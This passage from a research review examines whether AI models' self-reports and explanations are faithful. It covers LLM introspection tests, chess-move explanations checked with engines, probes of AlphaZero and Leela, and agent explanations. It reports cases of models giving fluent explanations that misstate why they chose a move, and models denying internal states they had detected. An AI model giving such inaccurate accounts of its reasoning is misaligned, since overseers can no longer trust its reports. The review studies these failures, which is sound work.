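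The probe scored 37.2% even before training, when the network's weights were random. Traces of a disturbance therefore spread through the network whether or not it has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model could report such an obvious trace without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

### Self-monitoring, or noticing that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that some of these tests don't require access to internal states, and that none of them establishes self-monitoring. They first examined experiments in which Ji-An and others sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations, showed the model examples from each group, and had it predict the group for new sentences. The predictions look like self-knowledge because the labels come from the model's own activations.

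However, simple classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before the network had processed them, did at least as well as the model. When the experimenters broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In a related test, models predicted how strongly they would hold to a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" when the prompt contradicted it. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", again did at least as well as the models.

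Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the input is the same with and without an injection. But Singh and colleagues point out that "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in that experiment. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone and used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these prompts as injections. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell these prompts from injections.

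The researchers could not run this test on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. They do not conclude that the models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach models to make the distinction. Their stricter standard requires a model to represent its state *as* a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in this sense.

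There seems to be no direct published reply to Singh and colleagues, but they cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) as a first step towards the evidence they want. The study traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Some features make the model answer "no" by default, and others respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the first group off. Naming the concept relies on largely different parts of the model. This mechanism is more complicated than a general push towards "yes", but it could still be a detector of unusual states, so the study doesn't settle the dispute.

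Macar and colleagues also found that Gemma could detect more than it reported. When they suppressed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training models to deny having thoughts may have made them deny injections they had detected.

There is good evidence that models can have information about themselves that an observer of their behaviour lacks, and that training can improve their reports, at least on narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues judge that this privileged access is possible but not universal or reliable. The evidence that models can monitor themselves is much weaker.

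An explanation may not need self-monitoring, however. In another of Lindsey's experiments, the experimenters put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude normally called the word an accident. If they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional and give a reason for it. The model could do this by checking whether the word fitted those activations, without representing them as its own thoughts. Its answer about intent would still depend on what had happened inside it, but the invented reason shows that the rest of the explanation doesn't have to.

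## How can an explanation of a chess move be checked?

When a model explains a diagnosis, it may make statements about the patient and about itself, and a tester can seldom fully verify either kind. In chess, the counterpart of a statement about the patient is a statement about the position, and most of the difficulty of checking it disappears. A line of text can record where every piece stands and whose turn it is, and a simple program can list every legal move. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and finds strong moves, can then judge each one. The engine Deep Blue beat a world champion in 1997, and the best engines today, such as Stockfish, are far stronger. They also give a principal variation, the sequence of best moves they expect from both sides.

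### Three questions about one comment

Suppose a model chooses a move and adds a comment on it. A tester can ask three things:

- Is the comment true of the position?
- Is the move good?
- Does the comment report why the model chose the move?

We can largely answer the first two questions using the rules of chess and an engine, but not the third, because an engine analyzes the board and not the model that chose the move.

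A comment can do well on one question and badly on another. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) describes a puzzle in which the best possible result was a draw. A model found the correct move, a pawn advance to h4, but wrote that the move began a winning plan. This comment was false, but it could still be faithful if the model chose the move because it mistook the position for a win.

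Few chess studies have evaluated explanations. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 that covered people, engines and language models. Sixty-three examined how a player chooses a move, but only six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful, and five whether they were faithful.

### Checking a comment claim by claim

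Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, built a method called ACT-Eval that addresses the first two questions. It has three steps:

1. A language model splits a comment into claims, and splits each claim into statements small enough to check. Every claim keeps the moves that lead up to it, because "White can capture the bishop" may be true after one sequence of moves and false after another.
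2. The same language model then acts as a judge and checks the statements with more than 15 tools. These can look up the piece on a square, list the squares it attacks, play out a sequence of moves or ask Stockfish for an evaluation.
3. The judge compares the claims with a list of ideas taken from expert commentary on the same move.

In one example, a comment on moving the queen to e4 contains three statements. The first, that the move centralises the queen, is true because the queen came from b1, on the edge of the board. The second, that the queen now attacks a bishop on b4, is false because the queen does not attack that square from e4. The third, that the queen is ready to advance along the e-file (the column it stands on), is false because a pawn on e5 blocks the way. ACT-Eval counts a claim as correct only if all its parts are, so the whole claim counts as false.

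For the second question, ACT-Eval compares the comment's verdict on the move with the engine's. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but losing a pawn matters more in a level game than in one that is already won. Hebbar's team therefore used a formula from the chess website Lichess to turn a score c into an estimated chance of winning:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

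A move that loses the equivalent of three pawns in a level position lowers the player's chance of winning from 50% to about 25%. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, the same loss lowers it only from about 98% to 93%. ACT-Eval counts a move as bad if it lowers the chance by more than 20 percentage points and as good if it lowers it by no more than 10. It leaves out the moves in between because people often disagree with the engine about them.

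### Error rates with and without tools

Hebbar and colleagues asked six models to explain moves to a club-level player. Of these moves, 75 came from a chess textbook, 50 from commentary on two 2026 tournaments, and 200 from positions where people are likely to make mistakes. Four of the models also wrote comments with access to the chess tools.

In the table, "false" is the share of checkable statements that failed the check, and "ideas" is the share of the experts' ideas that the comments covered. "Bad moves" is a score out of 100 that is high only if a model criticises most of the bad moves and few of the good ones.

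| Model | False, no tools | False, with tools | Ideas, no tools | Ideas, with tools | Bad moves, no tools | Bad moves, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% | 23.9 | 83.9 |
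| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | – | 16.0% | – | 40.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | – | 13.9% | – | 27.6 | – |

Gemini's results with tools are partly due to missing comments. In 29.8% of cases it reached its limit on tool calls before writing anything, so it covered no ideas and criticised no moves in those cases.

Tools more than halved GPT-5.4's error rate when the smallest statements were counted separately, but the share of its whole claims with no errors rose only from 53.9% to 59.4%. Once they had tools, the models seldom put a piece on the wrong square or suggested an illegal move. Most of the remaining mistakes concerned tactics, such as overlooking a defence to an attack.

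The improvement in spotting bad moves is larger, but GPT-5.4's tools included Stockfish, which also supplied the correct answers. Of the 265 moves that counted as clearly good or bad, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, only five of which were bad. With tools, it criticised 43, including all 41 bad ones. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can look up and report an engine's verdict, which is useful to a student, but not that it became better at judging moves itself.

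### True comments that miss the point

A comment can be entirely true and still leave out the reason the move works. No model covered more than 58.3% of the experts' ideas, and the tools made no difference for GPT-5.4.

Hebbar and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Black's queen gives check on h4, forcing White's king to g1. Black's rook then captures a bishop, which gives check again and opens a line from Black's queen to White's undefended queen. White has to deal with the check and loses the queen. One comment explained all of this. Another praised the move for turning Black's active queen and rook into "a direct mating net against the exposed king". Its statements were defensible and it rightly called the move strong, but it covered none of the experts' ideas because it never mentioned the rook's capture.

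The coverage score is a limited measure of quality because each list of ideas comes from a single expert source, so a comment that develops a different but sound line gets no credit. Different models tended to miss different ideas, so taking the best comment for each position, whichever model wrote it, raises coverage to 83.1%.

Coverage could be misleading as a measure of faithfulness. Suppose the possible rook capture played no part in a model's choice of the check on h4. A faithful explanation would leave the capture out and score zero, while an explanation that included it would score well but misreport how the model chose. False statements raise the same problem because the model may have based its move on the error, as with the drawn puzzle.

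ACT-Eval was not designed to detect such cases. The experimenters supplied both the position and the move, so the models were explaining a choice they had not made.

### The false comment that scored 4.9 out of 5

An easier way to grade comments is to ask a language model for a score. GCC-Eval, an earlier method by Kim and others, does this and gives the model an engine's analysis and a human comment for reference. One comment that Hebbar and colleagues tested received 4.9 out of 5 from GCC-Eval, although two of its three main claims were false and it covered none of the experts' ideas.

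To check whether this was a fluke, they graded 1,948 comments with both methods. ACT-Eval rated at least half the statements false in 451 of them, yet GCC-Eval gave 33.5% of those at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Among comments that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9% scored that high, and the share was the same for the mostly false ones. For Qwen3-8B, 7.4% of all comments and 8.0% of the mostly false ones did. GCC-Eval's scores therefore distinguished a fluent model from a clumsy one, but not a model's true comments from its false ones.

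Part of the trouble lies in what the judge had to score. A false statement about a move can be perfectly relevant to it.

ACT-Eval also relies on a language model judge to choose the tools and interpret their results, so four experienced players checked 50 of its verdicts. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83% to 94% of its "false" verdicts but only 14% to 57% of its "true" verdicts. The low agreement on "true" verdicts suggests that the judge misses many errors, although it comes from only 15 claims and the experimenters counted a player's answer of "mostly correct" as "incorrect". On 29 claims that all four players confidently rejected, the judge missed 21% with its tools and 48% without them.

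The judge also sometimes rejected true claims. One comment was that White could not prevent a knight move to b4. The judge tried several replies for White, found that the knight move was still legal after each one, and marked the claim false, although these results supported it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro acted as the judge instead, the three models ranked in the same order, but the error rates changed. GPT-5.4's rose from 9.5% to 12.8%, and Gemini's own fell from 7.5% to 3.2%. The error rates are therefore estimates that depend on the judge, even in a game with fixed rules.

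### Hiding the move and guessing it back

Parfenova approached the third question with a test called move recoverability. A model chooses a move and explains it, then a program removes the move from the explanation. Another model, the decoder, sees the position and the rest of the explanation and tries to guess the move. The idea is that if an explanation conveys what set the move apart, a reader should be able to work out the move.

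recoverability = moves guessed correctly / number of explanations

The main experiment used 200 endgame puzzles, positions with few pieces left. GPT-4.1-mini chose the moves and wrote explanations in three styles: brief, step by step, and as a teacher would. Acting as the decoder in separate runs, it recovered the move it had chosen in 38% to 40% of cases, depending on the style, but the correct solution in only 6% to 9%. In one puzzle, the decoder guessed e5 to e6, which was the model's chosen move, but the solution was d5 to e4.

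GPT-4.1-mini solved only about 8% of the puzzles, and a faithful explanation of a wrong move should lead the reader to that move. The low rate for correct solutions is therefore not a fault in the explanations.

The result for chosen moves depended heavily on the decoder. When Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-32B read the same explanations, recovery fell to between 6% and 10%. GPT-4.1-mini may have decoded its own wording better than the other models did, or it may have picked the same move again from the board, regardless of the explanation. Separating these possibilities requires measuring how often GPT-4.1-mini recovers the move from the board alone, but Parfenova reports that control only for the other two decoders.

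For those two, the controls covered 50 puzzles. The table shows how often each decoder's first guess was the chosen move.

| What the decoder saw | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The board alone | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| The board and the explanation with the move hidden | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The same, with all squares and other direct clues removed | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| The board and an explanation of a different puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
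| The board and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The board-only row is the baseline, like the prediction without an explanation in Mayne and colleagues' simulatability score. An explanation with the move hidden added at most 2.6 percentage points to this baseline, and both gains were small enough to be due to chance. Almost all the benefit of the full explanation came from naming the move.

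In another experiment, Qwen2.5-32B ranked all the legal moves in each position. It put the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the board, but in 26% when also given a brief explanation of a different puzzle. Plausible chess talk can evidently mislead a model even when it has nothing to do with the position. This result shows how an explanation affects the model reading it, but it doesn't reveal how the writer of the explanation chose its own move.

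### Does a recovered move show why the model chose it?

A low recovery rate is weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because the decoder may be a poor chess player. When Llama 3.3 70B tried to solve the puzzles itself, only 7% of its answers were legal moves. Parfenova argues that the decoders must have understood the task because they did well with full explanations. But a decoder can copy a move out of a text without knowing any chess, and it would need to know a good deal to work out which king move would "stop the pawn".

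About half of GPT-4.1-mini's chosen moves were also illegal. A decoder that guessed only legal moves could never have guessed those, even from a faithful explanation.

Some faithful reasons also fit more than one move. If a model moved its king only to bring it nearer the centre, and two squares would have done this equally well, a reader who knew the true reason would still have to guess which square the model chose.

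Hiding the move creates a further problem, because a reason for a chess move often partly describes it. The standard procedure left words about promotion in 57% of a sample of 60 explanations. Promotion is when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and becomes a stronger piece, usually a queen, so mentioning it can reveal the move in a position with one advanced pawn. The stricter procedure removes such words, but if the model advanced the pawn in order to promote it, the procedure also removes the true reason.

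High recovery would not prove faithfulness either. A model could always play the first legal move on a list and then write that the move "cuts the enemy king off from the last pawn". If only one move does that, a good decoder will recover it every time, although neither the king nor the pawn affected the choice. Recovery shows that an explanation is consistent with a move and specific enough to identify it, but, as Parfenova acknowledges, it doesn't give access to the process that produced the move.

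The models in this experiment were small or dated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports ratings of about 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where the median grandmaster has 2730. Using decoders of that strength would make the test much fairer. They might also guess many more moves from the board alone, which would make the board-only control even more important.

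### Comparing the move with the reasoning before it

If a model writes out its reasoning before it moves, a tester can check whether the move contradicts the reasoning. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained small models on chess in two stages. In the first, some models learned to name the best move immediately and others to write out the best line of four to six moves, counting both sides' moves. In the second, all the models wrote out reasoning and received rewards for good answers.

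The models trained on single moves came to write reasoning that did not fit their answers. In an example that scored 1 out of 10 for faithfulness, the model first considers king and rook moves, then gives a final answer with no real connection to what it wrote. The models trained on whole lines mostly avoided this. Yet in the runs with more training data, the single-move model played better. On a scale from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, its moves averaged 0.82, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on lines. A tester who judged only the quality of the moves would have preferred the model with the less informative reasoning.

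Dionisopoulos and colleagues had a language model score how well the reasoning matched the answer. A clear mismatch is good evidence that the text leaves out whatever decided the move, but a match is much weaker evidence that the text includes it, for the same reason that a recovered move is.

Testing what caused a move requires changing something and checking whether the move changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row, a simpler board game that models are less likely to have memorised from their training data. They first turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it had considered, the replies it expected and its answers to those replies. They then compared a formula that predicted the model's choice from the whole tree with one that used only the position immediately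 after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for every model they analysed. When only one formula was right, it was the second in 1,236 cases and the first in 512.

Finally, they deleted selected paragraphs from the reasoning and had the models choose again. The choice depended mostly on the paragraphs about immediate moves and much less on those about later moves. A model could therefore write a correct analysis several moves deep and choose a good move, even if the analysis had very little effect on the choice. Checking the analysis with an engine would not reveal this, because the engine would find no errors in it.

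## Can a strong game player's reasons be put into human terms?

A chess engine can support its move with a score and a principal variation, the line of play it considers best for both sides. These show that the move works, since anyone can play through the line and look for better replies. But the line ends in a position the engine scores highly, and a club player may not see what is good about it or why a more natural move would have been worse. Some engines also learned chess without human games, so their reasons may not match anything in a chess book.

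### The network and the search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, chooses moves using a neural network and a search. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe both. The network reads a position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. The search then uses them as follows:

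1. It follows a line of moves, favouring those to which the network gives a high probability.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there.
3. It passes this estimate back along the line, which affects the moves it explores next.
4. After many repetitions (800 for each move in the training games), it normally plays the move it has explored most.

A full explanation of a move by AlphaZero has to cover both its network and its search. Suppose the network gives a quiet rook move a probability of 50% and a knight sacrifice 4%, but AlphaZero plays the sacrifice because it keeps leading to good positions in the search. Someone who studied only the network would explain the rook move, which AlphaZero didn't play. Studying only the search would let them list the lines after the sacrifice, but not say why the final positions are good, because the network makes those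 estimates.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath's team tested whether the network represents concepts that people use. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores for things like king safety, which they took from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine. For each concept, they trained a probe to predict its value c from the network's activations z at one layer:

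ĉ = w · z + b

The training pushed most of the weights in w to zero, so the probe could use only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. They measured its success on new positions by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

After ten layers of the trained network, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Another could tell whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, and it was more accurate at later layers. The network therefore computes some consequences of possible moves before the search begins. Some concepts were harder to find, and many of the failures involved pawns.

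In 12 of the positions where the probe's errors were largest, its prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search will handle it, while AlphaZero's network apparently takes it into account.

McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe shows a correlation, not that the network uses the concept. It is hard to test for use by changing one concept and seeing whether the move changes, because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

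A concept can also be easy to find early in a network and harder to find later. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength. Probes found concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. AlphaZero's network showed a similar decline for threats and for the difference in material. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or they may encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, an explanation in terms of threats might describe an intermediate step and leave out what the network did with it.

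### Looking ahead without a search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found stronger evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) by changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its move. They studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero, with the engine's search switched off. The network alone still had a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

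The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though the knight doesn't move there.

Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes this easy to test with activation patching. Jenner's team replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this at the tenth layer for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square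 in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single attention weight that carries this information to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe that was given the first move predicted where the third would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

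In the knight puzzle, then, "this works because the rook gives checkmate on h4" would be only a partly faithful explanation of the network's choice, because Jenner and colleagues do not know exactly how the network looks ahead and did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies greatly between positions.

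The puzzles were also chosen to favour look-ahead, since they were difficult and the network had solved them all. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override look-ahead. In such a case, the network could represent the winning line without that line explaining the move the network chose.

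### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe for king safety can only find a concept that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked instead for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method in detail.

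It treats a concept as a vector v, which assigns a weight to each activation in a layer. To find one, the researchers compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one it rejected, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, zₜ⁻ is the activations after t moves of the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and minimising it keeps the concept simple. A vector of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so in practice the difference has to be larger than zero somewhere. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The method uses both parts of AlphaZero, taking the lines from the search and the activations from the network.

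Most of the vectors were useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them:

- *Is it advanced?* They looked for concepts in positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
- *Can it be taught?* They collected other positions in which the same vector favoured the preferred line. They then trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This student had to begin by agreeing with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of the moves, which ruled out 97.6% of the concepts.
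- *Is it new?* They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in its activations on human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

The last filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some grandmaster may still have had the idea.

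Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each was assigned three or four concepts and worked through three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

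| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight gains, two losses and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The average gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

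The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have done better because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players of this strength already look for unusual moves. In their experiment with the student network, a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than one trained on the concept. A similar comparison for grandmasters would have shown whether they had learned these concepts or only become used to AlphaZero's style. As it stands, the study shows that strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after seeing a few examples.

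The study also doesn't settle how to put the concepts into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice a queen a few moves later, whereas without the pawn on h6 White would be losing. This explains one plan clearly, but a second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the common idea as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, and admit that this may not capture it fully. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

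### Stories about Atari players

An agent's reasons are easier to put into words when its game is simple, but the words may be wrong. Many researchers have trained agents to play Atari video games from screen pixels and explained their behaviour with saliency maps. One common method blurs a small region of the screen and measures how much the agent's choice of action changes. Regions with a large effect appear bright on the map.

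Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three had further experimental evidence. One of the 46 claims was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could disprove this.

They then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the game itself:

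- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When the experimenters moved the bricks sideways, the brightness did not reliably follow the gap.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure, as if the agent were using the score to find its way. Altering the score made the agent play worse to varying degrees, but the maps hardly changed.
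- Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed at most a weak relationship, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect on their brightness.

The score experiment suggests that the map was right that the score mattered, but the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. The Breakout experiment is harder to interpret because it measured the map's brightness, not where the agent aimed. The agent might still aim at gaps, in which case the map would be a poor guide to the agent's behavior. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations, which researchers should then test by experiment.

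### Engines that supply a language model with facts

A language model can write much more fluently about a move than an engine can, so several groups have combined the two. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (Zang, Yu and Wan, 2019) trained a chess network together with models that wrote comments. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) instead used a separate engine, Leela, to give a language model short labels, such as "mistake" and the move Leela would have played instead. The language model turned these labels into a comment. Most human judges preferred these comments to an earlier system's in at least 72% of cases.

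The labels faithfully report Leela's evaluation but don't give the reasons for it. Any reason the language model adds comes from the amateur players' comments it was trained on. Lee and colleagues avoided much of this problem by concentrating on comments that describe, grade or compare moves, and leaving out those that explain the reasons for a move.

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), which also introduced the GCC-Eval scoring method, extracts concepts from a chess model and uses them to guide a language model's comment on a move. This connects the comment to what the chess model represents. But if the concepts come from probes, they may not have influenced the move.

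### QUEEN

In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues presented QUEEN, which chooses its own moves and explains them. It connects Leela's network to a language model with three billion weights, which can draw on Leela's activations at every word it writes. The researchers first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol explain 15,000 positions, discarded the answers that contained illegal moves or mistakes, and trained the model to imitate the rest. After that, they improved it in repeated rounds:

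1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the position after each of these moves.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position, with instructions not to add anything.
4. The researchers compare the old and new lines of play where they first differ, and discard the new explanation if Stockfish finds its move worse.
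5. They train the model to write the remaining explanations directly.

After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. The estimate comes from only 32 games. Leela's activations were essential early on. When the researchers trained a version with a written list of the pieces instead, its first move was acceptable on 9.7% of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with activations.

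Bhaskar and colleagues judge explanations by three criteria:

- *Accuracy* is whether the recommended move is good, which they measure by QUEEN's rating.
- *Substantiation* is whether the explanation backs up the move with a sound line of play. QUEEN's lines contained no mistakes in 68.8% of tactical puzzles and 66.6% of ordinary positions, slightly more than for the best general-purpose model.
- *Coherence* is the quality of the text, which GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 1 to 5. QUEEN received 3.51 for considering the relevant alternatives, 4.45 for fluency and 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts.

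None of these criteria tests faithfulness. QUEEN could choose a strong move for one reason, give a sound argument based on a different reason, and still score well on all three.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's move and then inventing a reason. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 53.8% of them. So QUEEN does not always copy Leela, but this doesn't show that its written reasons determine its choice. In their printed example, the text names the best move before it discusses the opponent's reply, so the discussion cannot have led to that choice.

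The training method makes this harder to judge. During training, the combined explanations summarise an analysis that the model has just carried out one position at a time. The finished model writes similar text without carrying out that analysis. It may do an equivalent calculation internally, as Leela's network seems to do in some puzzles, or it may have learned only what such a summary usually looks like. Researchers could investigate this by patching the activations for squares the explanation mentions and checking whether the move changes.

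### Testing an explanation on edited game states

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations against an agent's behaviour in Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. General knowledge of the game is therefore not enough to explain what a particular agent does.

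The FAX method has a language model draft an explanation using tools such as SHAP, and then check each doubtful claim. For example, if the draft says that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron, FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX drops or rewrites the claim.

To score a finished explanation, another language model derives five predictions from it. Each pairs an edit to the game state with the action that the agent should then take. The experimenters make each edit, run the agent and count the correct predictions.

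| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, after reconsidering its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reconsider its draft barely improved the score, but testing the claims more than doubled it. Every method that used a language model produced almost perfectly fluent explanations, so a reader could not have used fluency to pick out the better ones.

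The 46% score is not the share of statements that were true. The predictions depend on the explanation, so a simple explanation may get easier tests than an ambitious one. FAX also ran the agent more often than the competing methods did. Kim and colleagues did not test a version with as many extra runs that weren't aimed at particular claims, so some of the gain may come from seeing more of the agent's behaviour.

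The unfamiliar agents were important to the result. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, a language model without any tools scored 0.74 for faithfulness and FAX only 0.70, where chance is 0.5. The language model could apparently predict what a sensible classifier would do. When the experimenters retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, the language model's score fell, while FAX's stayed about the same.

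A tester could apply the same kind of test to QUEEN. If QUEEN wrote that it had rejected a capture because a bishop guarded the square, the tester could remove the bishop and see whether QUEEN then made the capture. But removing the bishop also changes the balance of material and may open lines for other pieces, so the result could be ambiguous. It would be better to move the bishop somewhere it no longer guards the square and little else changes, though in many positions this is impossible.

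## What changes when the questions are about general knowledge?

A tester who moves one bishop on a chessboard knows exactly what has changed. But people mostly ask language models open-domain questions, which are about the world in general and have no fixed rules or complete description of the situation. The table compares choosing a chess move with answering whether a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, a question from Chen and colleagues.

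| | The chess move | The bacon sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Does the input describe the whole situation? | Yes | No, it leaves out Morocco's religion, trade and restaurants |
| Is there a list of possible answers? | Yes, the legal moves | Only if the tester insists on yes or no |
| Who judges whether the answer is correct? | The rules and an engine | People or reference works, which may disagree |
| Can a tester alter the case and keep it natural? | Often, by moving a piece | Less often, because a different city differs in many ways |
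| How many good reasons can there be? | Often several, but an engine can test the moves they rely on | Many, with no agreed way to test or rank them |
| Does the answer come from the input or from memory? | The position is in the input, though a model may remember a move | Mostly from memory, unless the system supplies documents |

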